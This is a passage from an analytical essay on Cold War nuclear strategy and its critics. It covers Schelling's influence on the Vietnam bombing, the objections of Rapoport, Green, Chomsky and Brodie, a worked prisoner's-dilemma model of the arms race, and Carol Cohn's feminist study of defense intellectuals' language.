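Kaplan thinks he largely was. In a 2005 article, which opens History News Network's *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*, he writes that Schelling played a "crucial role" in the strategies that took the United States into the war. He says when Johnson and McNamara were looking in early 1964 for ways to step up military action, "they adopted Schelling's concept". Moyar also considers Schelling the most influential of the theorists behind the bombing.

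Schelling's ideas could have influenced the decision to bomb North Vietnam even though *Arms and Influence* appeared in 1966, a year after the bombing began. He had published articles on bargaining and limited war in the 1950s and *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960, and he could talk to McNaughton directly. The book's late date also counts slightly against him, because by 1966 he had been able to watch the campaign for months, and he discussed it as a difficult case of compellence without saying that the government should stop it.

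The disagreement with the Joint Chiefs is a stronger defense of Schelling. The main military alternative to gradual bombing in 1965 was heavier bombing, so if Johnson had rejected Schelling's ideas, he might well have killed more people and still failed. He could have chosen not to bomb at all, as Ball wanted, but most of his advisers thought that would mean losing South Vietnam. Officials also had other sources for the gradual approach, including Rostow's memorandum, McNaughton's superior McNamara's reading of the missile crisis, and Johnson's political worries. As early as 1962, the American team in the first SIGMA game tried bombing and gradual escalation and ended in a stalemate. Schelling later said that his theories had never directly influenced American policy in the Cold War. That is hard to reconcile with his work for McNaughton, but it may be true of the decision to bomb, and it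 would fit the historian Bruce Kuklick's view that officials mostly used such ideas to justify what they already wanted to do.

*Schelling*, a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns and Money, says that others have exaggerated Schelling's part in Vietnam, but it faults his theory for assuming that both sides would understand a message sent by force in the same way. A bombing campaign reaches many people with different interests, and it may strengthen those who want to fight. The objection is fair to his remark about "high fidelity" but less fair to the rest of the book, in which he warned that a government does not make decisions as one person does.

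Echevarria criticises Schelling for leaving out passion and the possibility that one side will accept any loss. He quotes Schelling's later explanation that the Americans had wanted to show the Viet Cong that they could tolerate more pain, "but they weren't rational". This explanation defends Schelling's theory poorly, because if Hanoi valued the South more than everything the Americans could bomb, the theory predicts that it would rationally fight on. Robert Johnson's group had reached that conclusion in 1964 without assuming that anyone in Hanoi was irrational.

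The theory's main weakness was that officials could not measure how much Hanoi valued its goal, so after each failure they could believe that the next step would be enough. Schelling's three-week limit, if Kaplan reports it correctly, would have protected them from this mistake, but they ignored it for more than three years. McNaughton had also rightly asked what to demand of Hanoi, and the government began bombing without an answer.

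Schelling stopped advising the government in 1970 in protest at Nixon's expansion of the war into Cambodia. Defenders cite this break, which ended his access to officials, as evidence that he opposed the war. But it came about eighteen months after Rolling Thunder ended, so it is weak evidence of what he thought about the bombing in 1965.

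## The case against strategic rationality, from the 1960s critics to later historians

In 1964, the year before the United States began its sustained bombing of North Vietnam, two American academics argued that the strategists' way of reasoning was unsound, regardless of the advice it produced. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist at the University of Michigan, made the argument in *Strategy and Conscience*. Philip Green, a political scientist, made it in an essay in the magazine *Dissent*, which he followed with a book, *Deadly Logic* (1966). If they were right, better photographs of Soviet missile sites would have corrected the strategists' figures but not the main fault, which was in their reasoning.

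### What game theory leaves out

Rapoport knew game theory well and used it in his own experiments. To analyse a conflict with it, a theorist lists the moves open to each player, gives every outcome a number for its value to each of them, and works out which moves serve each player best. A 1970 review of Rapoport's books in The New York Review of Books explains that the second step is flawed because someone has to rank even loyalty and prestige, and then say how much more one is worth than the other. The resulting figure looks exact even when it is a very rough guess. American officials had this problem with Hanoi in 1965, since nobody could say how much it valued the South.

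Rapoport called the limits of game theory as a guide to decisions in a conflict "insuperable". He thought it was useful as a source of insight, like psychology, and said that genuine game theorists claimed no more for it. He blamed the larger claims on the military profession and the people around it.

Rapoport also accused the strategists of treating the conflict with the Soviet Union as a zero-sum game, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses, although both countries would lose a nuclear war. The charge fits some of RAND's early work. Weintraub (2016), in *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, describes how RAND's mathematicians modelled duels between aircraft and the pursuit of bombers by fighters, where one side's loss is the other's gain. The charge does not fit Schelling, who was interested mainly in opponents who also have something in common, and who called the second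 part of *The Strategy of Conflict* "A Reorientation of Game Theory". Green, also a critic of the strategists, wrote that they all agreed that war was not zero-sum.

Rapoport's moral objection is harder to answer. Game theorists usually assume that each player cares only about his own outcome. Rapoport wrote that nobody can play chess once he sees the pieces as living souls. He suspected that the theory only looked neutral, and that its prestige was helping to make war seem normal for civilized nations again. (Carol Cohn later made a related argument about the strategists' language.) The mathematics can include concern for the people on the other side, as a theorist could reply, but the strategists seldom used it that way. When McNamara compared missile forces in 1961, he counted the destruction of Soviet cities as a measure of what each force could do, and never as a harm.

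### Assumptions presented as findings

In *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, Green complained that the strategists presented their political preferences as scientific results. This made citizens who opposed nuclear deterrence seem ignorant or biased, when they might simply have wanted a different kind of world.

Green's main example was Herman Kahn, who argued that the United States could survive and recover from a nuclear war if it prepared properly. Kahn relied on a 1958 RAND study of civil defence. Green found that the attacks Kahn called "likely" would kill anywhere from 2 million to 90 million people, and that Kahn gave no reason for preferring one figure to another, so nobody else could repeat the analysis. Kahn also assumed that an industrial economy could lose some of its parts without much harm to the rest. In *On Thermonuclear War* he admitted that "we did not look at the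 interaction among the effects we did study". He was confident that the country could handle the radioactivity, the physical destruction or the casualties separately, but had some doubts about all three at once.

This was a serious gap. Suppose a country has a 90 percent chance of coping with each of those three problems. If the problems were independent, it would have a 73 percent chance of coping with all three. But radioactivity would keep repair crews away from damaged power stations, and a country that had lost many of its doctors and engineers would cope worse with everything else. The true chance would therefore be lower than 73 percent, and Kahn had not studied how much lower.

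Schelling's work was more careful. In one of his experiments, two people who could not communicate each proposed a way to divide $100 between them, and they got the money only if their proposals matched. Most proposed an even split. Schelling concluded that opponents can coordinate without talking if there is an obvious place to stop, and that the line between using nuclear weapons and not using them might be such a place in a limited war. Green objected that the volunteers shared a culture, had little at stake and weren't enemies. The psychologist Morton Deutsch made volunteers somewhat hostile to each other in similar experiments and tentatively reached the opposite conclusions from Schelling.

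Green was right that the experiment could not support a policy by itself. Still, no government used a nuclear weapon in any of the Cold War's limited wars. Schelling's idea would predict this, but fear of retaliation would explain it just as well.

Green also thought deterrence theory required too much of governments. The leaders of every nuclear power had to act rationally most of the time, and to do so for the sake of deterrence rather than any other goal. But military steps that each make sense in the short run can together lead to a war nobody wanted. Governments also do not make decisions as a single person would. Officials in Washington fought over what the national interest was and passed distorted information to their superiors, as they had in what Green called "the fabulous missile gap". The bargaining over the number of Minuteman missiles supports this point.

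Green worried most about the effect on democracy. If people could become recognized experts only by accepting deterrence, its opponents would no longer be heard, and nobody would study disarmament as seriously as Kahn had studied shelters. His example was J. David Singer, who tried to use the strategists' reasoning to argue for disarmament and, in Green's opinion, made a better case against it than for it. Green took this as a sign that the expertise was biased, but it could also mean that the proposals for disarmament were weak.

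### Chomsky on the authority of experts

The linguist Noam Chomsky was much angrier when he wrote *The Responsibility of Intellectuals* (1967), after almost two years of bombing in North Vietnam. He argued that intellectuals in free countries have the leisure, training and access to information to find out what their governments are doing, and so have a duty to speak the truth and expose lies. He thought there was no body of theory about foreign affairs that a layman could not understand, and called "the cult of the experts" self-serving and fraudulent.

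Chomsky was scathing about Kahn, who he thought offered a vocabulary and an appearance of rationality but no testable theory. Kahn had written, for example, that the United States should probably spend somewhat less than $5 billion a year on civil defence, to avoid provoking the Russians. Chomsky asked why the figure was not $50 billion, or $5.

He also wrote a parody of Kahn's reasoning. In it, American leaders think as Kahn does, Kahn would rather have everyone communist than everyone dead, and retaliating after an all-out attack on American cities would leave everyone dead. The Americans would therefore not retaliate, so the Soviets should attack at once. The parody is a fair warning that a neat argument is only as good as its premises. It works less well against Wohlstetter's study of air bases, because the Air Force could check whether low-flying aircraft could get under its radar.

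Chomsky's better argument was about which questions the experts treated as serious. He noticed that commentators called critics of the war responsible if they discussed tactics, and emotional or hysterical if they asked whether the United States had any right to be fighting in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy wrote in January 1967 that the main argument over the war "turns on tactics, not fundamentals". Trained experts can claim special skill in tactics, so they have a motive to treat tactical problems as the only real ones. Chomsky later added in *The Menace of Liberal Scholarship* that a professional tends to define his problems by the technique he has mastered.

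Schelling's testimony to a House committee in January 1965, a few weeks before the bombing campaign, shows what Chomsky meant. Schelling said that if all of Asia became communist, the West would be shut out of a large part of the world that was poor and potentially hostile, and the United States might lose confidence in itself. These were political opinions that any citizen was entitled to dispute, not conclusions from bargaining theory. But Chomsky went too far when he treated the experts' knowledge as worthless. The experts in Robert Johnson's group of officials correctly predicted in 1964 that Hanoi would endure the bombing.

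### Brodie against his colleagues

Bernard Brodie's criticism carried more weight with other strategists because he had helped to found their field and had once wanted it to be more scientific. His 1949 article "Strategy as a Science" urged strategists to learn from the methods of economics. By the early 1970s he thought they relied on those methods too much. "Why Were We So (Strategically) Wrong?" (1971) blamed the failure in Vietnam partly on civilian strategists who were good at comparing the costs of weapons but knew little history or politics. In *War and Politics* (1973), Brodie also rejected Wohlstetter's view that the balance of terror was delicate. Wohlstetter had analyzed whether a surprise attack could succeed, and Brodie answered that leaders are very reluctant to take such a monstrous risk without an overwhelming reason.

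As far as anyone can tell, the missile gap years support Brodie on that last point. But knowing history did not make him consistently more cautious than his colleagues. According to a review of his work in The New York Review of Books, he disliked McNamara's policy of relying on conventional forces for as long as possible in a European war. He thought the United States had brought on the Berlin and Cuban crises by seeming too afraid of escalation, and that it should have shown more willingness to use nuclear weapons.

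### An arms race as a matrix

The best-known model in this debate is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate, and each does better by refusing, although both would gain if both cooperated. In an arms race, each side chooses between building more missiles and holding back. The payoffs below are invented, with the American one first.

| | Soviet Union holds back | Soviet Union builds |
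|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the Soviet Union holds back, the United States gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If the Soviet Union builds, the United States gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. The United States does better by building either way, and so does the Soviet Union. So both build and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back.

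The result can change if the game is repeated. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another one, and that the Soviet Union plays "tit for tat", holding back in the first round and then copying the United States' previous move. If the United States always holds back, its expected total is 3/(1 − *p*). If it always builds, it gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, so its expected total is 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Always holding back gives the higher total whenever *p* is more than one third. At *p* = 0.9, for example, the expected totals are 30 for holding back and 13 for building.

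Rapoport tested this kind of game on pairs of students, who played 300 rounds for money without talking to each other. By the end, more than half of the pairs of men had settled into steady cooperation. Women cooperated less, for unclear reasons. Some players kept cooperating for a long time with a partner who kept exploiting them, but this failed to win the partner over about two and a half times as often as it succeeded. Tit for tat avoids this problem because it punishes each betrayal once. Rapoport later entered it in two computer tournaments, and it won both.

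But tit for tat requires each side to see what the other has done. Suppose both countries are following it and American intelligence wrongly reports, in a single round, that the Soviets have built weapons. The United States builds in the next round, the Soviet Union copies it in the round after that, and from then on they take turns building. Each now averages 2 per round instead of 3. The missile gap was an error of this kind, and it lasted about four years.

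The result also changes with the payoffs. Suppose that being the only one to build is worth 2 instead of 4, because a lead costs money and frightens the other side. Each country now prefers to hold back if the other does, and to build if the other builds. If *q* is the chance that the other side will build, holding back is worth 3(1 − *q*) and building is worth 2 − *q*, so a country should hold back if *q* is below one half. Neither side wants superiority, but they may still have an arms race if each thinks the other will probably build.

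Schelling knew this problem well. Isaac (2018), in *Strategy as Intellectual History*, retells Schelling's story of a homeowner who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he fears that the homeowner will, the homeowner may shoot because she knows he fears it, and so on.

An analyst can solve either version of the arms race correctly and still give bad advice, because he cannot learn from the mathematics whether Soviet leaders value a lead at 4 or at 2. He will look for ways to punish cheating if he assumes it is 4, and for ways to reassure them if he assumes it is 2. In 1961 American officials did not try to find out which it was. The table also represents each government as a single player with only two moves, which leaves out the Air Force's struggle with McNamara and the possibility of offering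 to accept inspectors.

### Rules in place of judgment

Half a century after Rapoport and Green, *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (Erickson, Klein, Daston and colleagues, 2013) placed these disputes in a longer history. It argues that in the two decades after the Second World War, American social scientists came to think of rationality as following rules, preferably rules so exact that a machine could apply them. Such a rule, or algorithm, must leave nothing to the discretion of whoever applies it, work for a whole range of starting data, and reliably reach a result.

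The older idea of reason had included judgment, which a doctor uses when she decides, without a rule to tell her so, that the standard treatment is wrong for a particular patient. Erickson and colleagues point out that before the twentieth century many people considered mechanical calculation the opposite of intelligence. Charles Babbage, who designed calculating machines in the nineteenth century, concluded that even complex computation took little or no intelligence. Employers gave such work to badly paid clerks and later to machines. The Cold War hope that the same kind of procedure could guide a decision about nuclear war seemed new.

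They open with Merrill Flood, a RAND mathematician who helped formulate the prisoner's dilemma. Around 1952 he offered a babysitting job to whichever of his three teenage children would do it for the least money, and let them make a deal among themselves before bidding. After a week they had no deal, and the winning bid was ninety cents, which was irrational by Flood's calculations. He compared their mistake to that of warring nations that cannot agree to split the difference. He seems not to have considered that the children might have cared about something other than the money.

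*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* uses the Berlin Airlift as an example of rules that worked well, within limits. In 1948 and 1949 the Western allies supplied West Berlin by air after the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways. The operation took up 14 percent of the US Air Force's budget. The mathematician George Dantzig had recently invented linear programming, a method for solving problems such as finding the largest tonnage that a given number of aircraft and crews can deliver, and Air Force planners applied it to the airlift. They lacked the computing power and information to find the best plan, so they learned to accept one that was good enough (Goederle, 2016, *Erickson et al.: How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*), a standard that takes some judgment to set.

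Their chapter on the Cuban missile crisis contrasts Kahn with two psychologists, Charles Osgood and Irving Janis. Kahn believed that the principles of rational choice could explain everything about nuclear war. Osgood doubted that frightened people could reason as Kahn required. He proposed that one side make a series of small concessions to reduce tension and invite the other to do the same. Janis studied how members of a close group talk one another into bad decisions.

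Another chapter is about Robert Freed Bales, a Harvard social psychologist who used hidden observers to watch small groups and sorted everything the members said or did into twelve categories, such as "agrees" and "shows tension". He believed all such groups passed through the same three phases. The Air Force paid him to apply his findings at RAND, and he thought his scheme could describe the steps of air defence, from watching the sky to organizing a response.

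The book's examples are more varied than its thesis suggests. Its Cold War rationalists include Rapoport, who spent years attacking Kahn, and Schelling, who doubted that zero-sum games were much use for strategy. Erickson and colleagues concede that the rationalists had no common programme, but say a belief in rules united them. The rationalists may well have shared that belief, but some recommended an arms build-up and others disarmament, so it can't by itself explain why the government chose the build-up.

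This is close to van Dongen's (2014) main complaint in *The historical contingency of rationality*, an otherwise admiring review of the book. He thought the book left largely unanswered why people expected methods like game theory to work in so many situations when they had succeeded in so few. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, where the book's authors worked together, points to lavish funding, new institutions such as RAND and the fear of a catastrophic war. Van Dongen suggested that officials also liked the methods' conclusions.

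Van Dongen compared two scientists who advised on the bomb. Niels Bohr wanted openness about nuclear knowledge and had lost his access to leaders by 1950, while John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, supported the arms race and remained in demand. Neither could prove his case, so van Dongen hypothesized that what they recommended mattered more than how they reasoned. Two men are not much evidence, but if he is right, the critics of the 1960s overstated the method's influence on what governments did.

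Game theory may also have mattered less at RAND than its critics assumed. According to Weintraub, systems analysis dominated RAND's interests by the 1960s. In *The World the Game Theorists Made* (2015), which Weintraub also discusses, Erickson describes game theory as a loose collection of metaphors, notations and techniques with no fixed message.

### The defence of explicit models

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, defended the strategists in *Strategic Studies and Its Critics* (1968). He thought some of the attacks on them were too scurrilous to deserve a reply, but that others raised important issues.

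The defenders first argued that nobody had any experience of a war between two nuclear powers, the same argument that had given civilians their opening in the 1940s. A model at least lets a planner think about events that have not happened. Wohlstetter used a version of this argument against the scientists who discussed disarmament at the early Pugwash conferences, saying that none of them had studied the military operations likely in a nuclear war. Green replied that computers had not made Kahn's studies any more empirical than the opinions of the philosopher Bertrand Russell. He was right that both sides lacked data, but that was a reason for both to be modest and gave the critics no advantage.

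The second argument is that other people can see where to attack an explicit model. Kahn wrote that there was no reason to think sophisticated models were more misleading than the simple models and analogies people use anyway. Vietnam supports him, since McNamara's belief in gradual pressure was based in good part on an informal analogy with the Cuban missile crisis. Kahn also said in print that he had ignored the interaction between radioactivity and destruction, so Green could object to the omission. Green could not have checked a general's unexplained confidence that the country would recover.

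Third, the strategists could point to what military judgment had produced without them. Ward Wilson, writing on deterrence, quotes the historian David Alan Rosenberg on the Strategic Air Command's first war plan, from 1948, whose aim points were chosen mainly for "the annihilation of population". In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration adopted massive retaliation, threatening a nuclear response even to limited attacks. According to E-International Relations, civilian think tanks objected that the Soviets might misread the threat, or might not believe that the United States would risk its own cities for an ally, and that a president facing a small attack would have to choose between nuclear war and doing nothing. These objections were good and helped to discredit a dangerous policy.

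Models also led some strategists to conclusions that a simple hawk would have rejected. Oskar Morgenstern, von Neumann's co-author, argued from game theory that the United States should want the Soviet Union to have a nuclear force that could survive an attack. The reason is the same as in the burglar story, where a man who knows he would survive the other's first shot has less reason to shoot first. Wohlstetter denied that his method took the government's aims for granted. His RAND paper *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design* describes studies that examined the choice of ends as well as means when other governments were likely to oppose them.

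In 2014 the economist Alexander Field wrote that game theory offers little guidance about behaviour in a world of potential conflict. Zagare (2018) defended the theory in *Explaining the Long Peace*, replying that Field had attributed to von Neumann a view of the superpowers that had no basis in fact. The article's subtitle, "Why von Neumann (and Schelling) Got It Wrong", shows that Zagare was not defending the men who made the theory famous.

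These replies refute the claims that formal analysis is worthless and that the strategists would have done better simply to trust experienced officers. They do not answer Green's complaint about the options that analysts left out. Readers can examine the assumptions that a model's author writes down, but they could not learn from Kahn's tables that nobody had studied disarmament with the same care. Secrecy weakened the second argument further. Outsiders could criticise *On Thermonuclear War* because it was published, but they could not check RAND's classified studies or the Air Force estimates behind them.

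The comparison with the generals also set a low standard. Brodie had worked out the main condition for deterrence by 1946 without a formal model, and William Kaufmann argued against massive retaliation in 1956 by drawing mostly on politics and recent history.

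## Carol Cohn and the feminist critique, 1987 to the present

Carol Cohn went to hear the strategists talk, whereas Rapoport and Green had criticised their writing. In the summer of 1984 she was one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women, at a two-week university workshop on nuclear weapons and arms control. The lecturers were prominent defense intellectuals, and their calm about nuclear war appalled and fascinated her. The university's centre for defence technology and arms control offered her the chance to stay, and she spent the next year there trying to find out how they could think that way. Her *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) resulted from that year and is still the best-known feminist study of nuclear strategy.

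Cohn attended lectures, argued with analysts, and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training. She liked many of the men she met and thought them unusually funny, intelligent and decent, so she could not explain their work by calling them callous. She came to believe that their specialist vocabulary was a large part of the explanation. She called it "technostrategic" because the strategists had built it from technical ways of thinking, such as game theory and systems analysis.

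Cohn's year of listening was a good way to learn how people there talked at work, which remarks they ignored and how a newcomer changed, but it told her little about what happened elsewhere. She did not name the university or most of the speakers, so nobody can check her quotations or judge how typical the place was. She had no comparison group, such as trainee surgeons, and gave no systematic results from her interviews with students. She also observed teachers and analysts rather than the officials who chose which missiles to buy, and did so about 25 years after the missile gap.

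### Clean bombs and Christmas trees

Cohn noticed the euphemisms first. A "clean bomb" was a hydrogen bomb that released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. A "countervalue attack" meant destroying cities, and "collateral damage" usually meant dead people. Analysts also spoke of "surgically clean" strikes, nuclear attacks that would supposedly destroy the enemy's weapons and command posts and hurt little else. Cohn found government estimates that such an attack would kill between 2 million and 50 million people.

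When President Ronald Reagan named the new MX missile "the Peacekeeper", the analysts laughed at him. But they called it a "damage limitation weapon", on the theory that it could destroy Soviet missiles before the Soviets fired them. Each MX was to carry ten warheads with a combined power of 250 to 400 Hiroshima bombs.

Cohn had expected to need to eavesdrop for sexual imagery, but the lecturers used it openly. One professor explained that the MX missile would go into the newest Minuteman silos because they were "the nicest hole". On a tour of a nuclear submarine, an officer asked the visitors whether they wanted to pat a missile. Some feminists already explained the arms race as "missile envy". Cohn found that too simple and warned against reading the men's motives from their metaphors, which came from the wider culture. She asked instead how the metaphors helped them do the work. Patting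 a missile is a way of claiming it, but people also pat babies and dogs, so the gesture makes the missile seem small and harmless.

Some of Cohn's readings are more convincing than others. A former Pentagon target analyst told her that plans for limited nuclear war were ridiculous because the whole thing was "a pissing contest" in which each side would use everything it had. Cohn heard this both as a warning and as a way of reducing the war to a boys' game. The warning seems more important, since he was using the image to attack the plans. Another lecturer illustrated deterrence with his threat to break his teenage son's arm if the boy turned on the television again. Cohn thought this showed that American policy was really about a stronger party imposing its will. That is a lot to conclude from one example, and deterrence as Schelling defined it doesn't require the two sides to be equal.

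Cohn found the homely words more puzzling. Sailors called the missile compartment of a Trident submarine "the Christmas tree farm", and officials called the president's yearly plan for producing warheads "the shopping list". Cohn suggested that such words made the weapons seem tame. They may have that effect, but people in most trades name new machines after familiar things, and "silo" may have been chosen only because somebody needed a short word. She also noticed that the analysts spoke of weapons as if they were alive. Missiles had "survivability", and one warhead "killed" another, which was "fratricide" if both belonged to the same side.

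### Learning to speak it

Cohn soon found that the vocabulary was fun. Submarine-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs) were "slick'ems", and the aircraft from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war (the NEACP) was "kneecap". Few people believed he would reach it in time. She thought the joke let them go on discussing an idea they might otherwise have rejected. Nearly everyone she observed enjoyed the words, men and women, hawks and doves. People who used them belonged with the lecturers who dropped remarks about what they had told Kennedy.

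The more Cohn talked this way, the less nuclear war frightened her, partly because she was busy decoding acronyms and partly because she felt in control, as if mastering the words meant mastering the weapons. She also thought the language changed a speaker's point of view. To show this, she compared two descriptions of the aftermath of a nuclear attack. A Japanese novelist, drawing on survivors' memories, described black, hairless, faceless figures screaming in the dust. An American general described the difficulty of maintaining communications in a "nuclear environment" full of jamming and damaged equipment. More vivid words would not make the general's account like the novelist's, because he spoke as someone who would have to use nuclear weapons, while the survivors had been their victims.

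Cohn meant that the analysts' way of talking gave them no occasion to think about dying in a war, not that they thought they would live through one. Ellsberg and Enthoven, at RAND, are counterexamples. They spoke the language as well as anyone, yet they turned down a good pension because they expected to die before they could collect it.

### Who or what the theory is about

Cohn's most important argument is about what strategic analysis takes as its subject. Her example comes from a 1985 magazine article by the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who imagined that both superpowers had given up multiple-warhead missiles and kept only single-warhead ones. An attacker needs about two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo, so it would use up two missiles for every one it destroyed. Krauthammer concluded that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed".

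Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If each missile has one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 of the victim's missiles and has none left against the other 50. If each has ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 of the victim's missiles with 20 and keep 80. This is why many strategists considered missiles with several warheads dangerous in a crisis. The arithmetic is sound, but it counts the victim in the first case as better off than the attacker, even though a hundred nuclear weapons have just exploded in the victim's country and none in the attacker's.

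Cohn concluded that the theory was about the weapons, and that human deaths were "collateral" to its subject. The analysts also measured a government's incentive to strike first by how many missiles it would have left, without asking why it would want a war. Brodie had made nearly the same objection to Wohlstetter's work more than a decade earlier, without drawing on feminist theory.

The criticism fits calculations of this kind and RAND's studies of bomber bases, but not Schelling's bargaining theory, which was about what an opponent values and fears. The missile arithmetic also had a humane purpose, to find forces that would give neither side a reason to fire first. Analysts could leave out the deaths because they assumed everyone wanted to avoid them. That is a reasonable shortcut for choosing which missile to build, but a bad one for deciding whether a nuclear war would be worth fighting.

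Cohn cites interviews by Steven Kull in which some strategists admitted, at least some of the time, how far the models were from reality. They justified still using the models by saying that other people believed in them, but could not name any of these people when Kull asked.

### What Cohn could no longer say

Cohn at first asked her questions in ordinary English. However well informed the questions were, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. So she began to use terms like "escalation dominance" and "preemptive strikes", and the same men gave her long and interesting answers.

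She then found that she could not express her concerns in the new vocabulary. It had no word for "peace", for example. The nearest term was "strategic stability", which meant a balance in the numbers and types of weapons, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist. Worse, she began to lose sight of her concerns in her own thinking. She could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn. She might get excited about a new military argument for promising not to use nuclear weapons first, and realise only a day or two later that she had forgotten the moral one. Sometimes she reached what felt like a discovery, then remembered that she had known it before she came.

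This is the account of one person, who arrived and left as a critic of nuclear weapons. It is still good evidence that the change can happen, because Cohn had prepared herself to resist it and admitted it despite her embarrassment. Other newcomers told her that they too had stopped noticing the language after a while. The account is weaker evidence that the language caused the change, because familiarity alone might have caused it. Medical students, for example, get used to corpses, and might do so whatever words their teachers used.

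Cohn had trouble asking why the United States planned against what the Soviet Union could do instead of trying to judge what it meant to do. Analysts told her that nobody could be sure of Soviet intentions. She answered that people who ask only what an enemy can do soon assume that he intends to do it. That happened in the missile gap, but the estimators also misjudged Soviet intentions, so her question would have helped only if they had been willing to doubt their answer.

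### Does the language cause the decisions?

Near the beginning of her article, Cohn writes that the language "both reflects and shapes" the American nuclear project. Near the end, she more cautiously suggests that strategic talk is mostly a "gloss", an "ideological curtain" that hides the real reasons for building weapons, and that officials use it far more often to justify decisions than to make them.

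Both claims can be true, since a vocabulary might change how analysts think without much affecting what the government buys. But if it has little effect on what the government buys, it can be blamed for less harm. The bargaining over Minuteman missiles, for example, would probably have ended near 1,000 even if McNamara's analysts had said "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage". The language could still have done harm indirectly, by making outside objections sound inexpert, so that officials did not have to answer them.

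Cohn drew a warning from this for the many opponents of nuclear weapons who were learning the language to gain influence. If the decisions were made elsewhere, they would gain less influence than they hoped, and learning the language would still change them. But if they refused to learn it, nobody would listen. She wrote that she had no solution.

### "I felt like a woman"

Cohn's later work is more about gender than vocabulary. In the abstract of *Wars, Wimps, and Women* (Cohn 1993), she says that masculinity does not sufficiently explain how these men think about war, and that she found many ways to understand them that had little to do with gender. But she thought masculinity did explain why they found some things so hard to say.

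Her main example, retold in *The Relevance of Gender for Eliminating Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Cohn, Hill and Ruddick, 2005), came from a physicist who modelled nuclear attacks. When he and his colleagues changed some of a model's assumptions, the number of immediate deaths fell from 36 million to 30 million. Everyone was nodding and saying how good it was, "only 30 million", when he realized what they were saying and blurted it out. Nobody replied or looked at him. "It was awful," he told Cohn. "I felt like a woman." He took care never to speak out like that again.

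Cohn, Felicity Hill of Greenpeace and the philosopher Sara Ruddick argued that people sort qualities into pairs, such as rational and emotional or strong and weak, and think of the first in each pair as masculine and better. A remark that sounds emotional therefore loses value whoever makes it, and people learn not to make such remarks. They called this a "preemptive deterrent" to thought, borrowing the strategists' vocabulary. If they are right, the strategists excluded concern for human bodies without examining whether it led to bad analysis.

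The physicist's story is a single anecdote, but he connected it with gender himself. His colleagues may have stayed silent because they despised him, or because they were ashamed that he was right. They were not wrong to be glad that six million fewer people would die. McNamara's complaint that the SIGMA war games gave too much weight to emotions is better evidence that dismissing emotions can damage a decision, although nobody knows whether he thought of emotions as feminine.

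Cohn had a similar experience in a war game. Rofer recounts in *The Limiting Language of Nuclear Strategists* that Cohn's team refused to use its nuclear weapons and Cohn was called a wimp, as if the choice had no reasoning behind it. Rofer, who spent 35 years as a chemist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thinks that presidents hide their restraint for fear of the same insult. One of her examples is Kennedy's secret promise to take American missiles out of Turkey. Officials who did not know about the promise could mistakenly believe that pressure alone had worked on Khrushchev.

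Cohn and colleagues applied the argument to Iraq. In 1990 Cohn heard a defense intellectual ask whether President George H. W. Bush had "the stones for war", a question that makes a decision not to fight a failure of manhood. She and her colleagues argued that before the invasion of 2003, Americans saw weapons inspections as feeble because they too seemed unmanly. This is one of their better cases, because the inspections of the 1990s had worked and people underrated them. But Americans were also frightened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a leader may fear looking weak simply because opponents will then push harder. Schelling had counted lost prestige among the consequences of giving in without mentioning gender. To separate the effect of gender from that of reputation, researchers would need cases in which two policies carried the same risk to a country's reputation and officials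 rejected the one they thought unmanly.

More recent attempts to connect talk to policy have not solved this problem. CSIS's *Addicted to Dominance* links President Donald Trump's nuclear policy to an ideal of masculine dominance, and quotes a senior official's remark that "real men fight real wars". The official was explaining the Pentagon's shift in focus in 2018 from small wars to China and Russia, but the Pentagon also had other reasons for that shift. genderED's *Bombs, Brexit Boys and Bairns* makes a stronger claim, that Britain's decision to raise the ceiling on its stockpile of warheads cannot be fully explained without considering gender. Proving that would require first ruling out the ordinary military and political explanations.

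Women who have worked in the field support part of Cohn's account. New America's *The "Consensual Straitjacket"* draws on interviews with 23 women who had held senior jobs in nuclear policy since the 1970s. The title comes from Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief. According to Ms.'s *What Four Decades of Women Working in Nuclear Policy Found* (2019), women felt they had to fit a mould to be taken seriously, but men could not voice all their ideas either. The Fuller Project reports that the women rejected the idea that women are more dovish than men.

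Cohn's theory does not depend on that notion, since she thought the language changed women and men alike. By early 2022 women headed both the Department of Energy and the agency that maintains American warheads, and the government was still modernising its arsenal. Cohn could have predicted this, but so could someone who thinks gender has little to do with nuclear policy.

### Jargon and distance

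One objection to Cohn is that every dangerous profession has jargon, and some of it is useful. The term "second-strike force", for example, names a distinction that the journalist Richard Rovere missed when he wrote about deterrence in plain English. This is a good answer to Cohn's complaints about acronyms and nicknames, but a weaker one to her argument about the subject of the analysis, because surgeons use plenty of ugly slang and their work still brings them back to the patient.

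People may also need some emotional distance to think about a catastrophe at all. Stronger feelings would not necessarily change what strategists recommend, since the analysts who finished RAND's hydrogen bomb study were horrified by their results and still wanted the United States to get the bomb first.

Alexis Schlotterback, an analyst at the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, makes a different objection in Global Security Review's *Yes, You Can Be a Feminist and Still Support Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). She argues that Cohn offers no alternative account of why nuclear war has not happened, and that patriarchy cannot explain why wars begin when they do, because peaceful countries have it too. The second point is a good one against anyone who says that masculinity causes wars, though Cohn had already rejected the simplest version of that idea. As for the first, Cohn did not set out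 to provide such an account, and a critic can show that a way of reasoning leaves out the victims without having a better theory of deterrence. But a government deciding what to do with its missiles needs one, and Cohn left building alternatives to later work.

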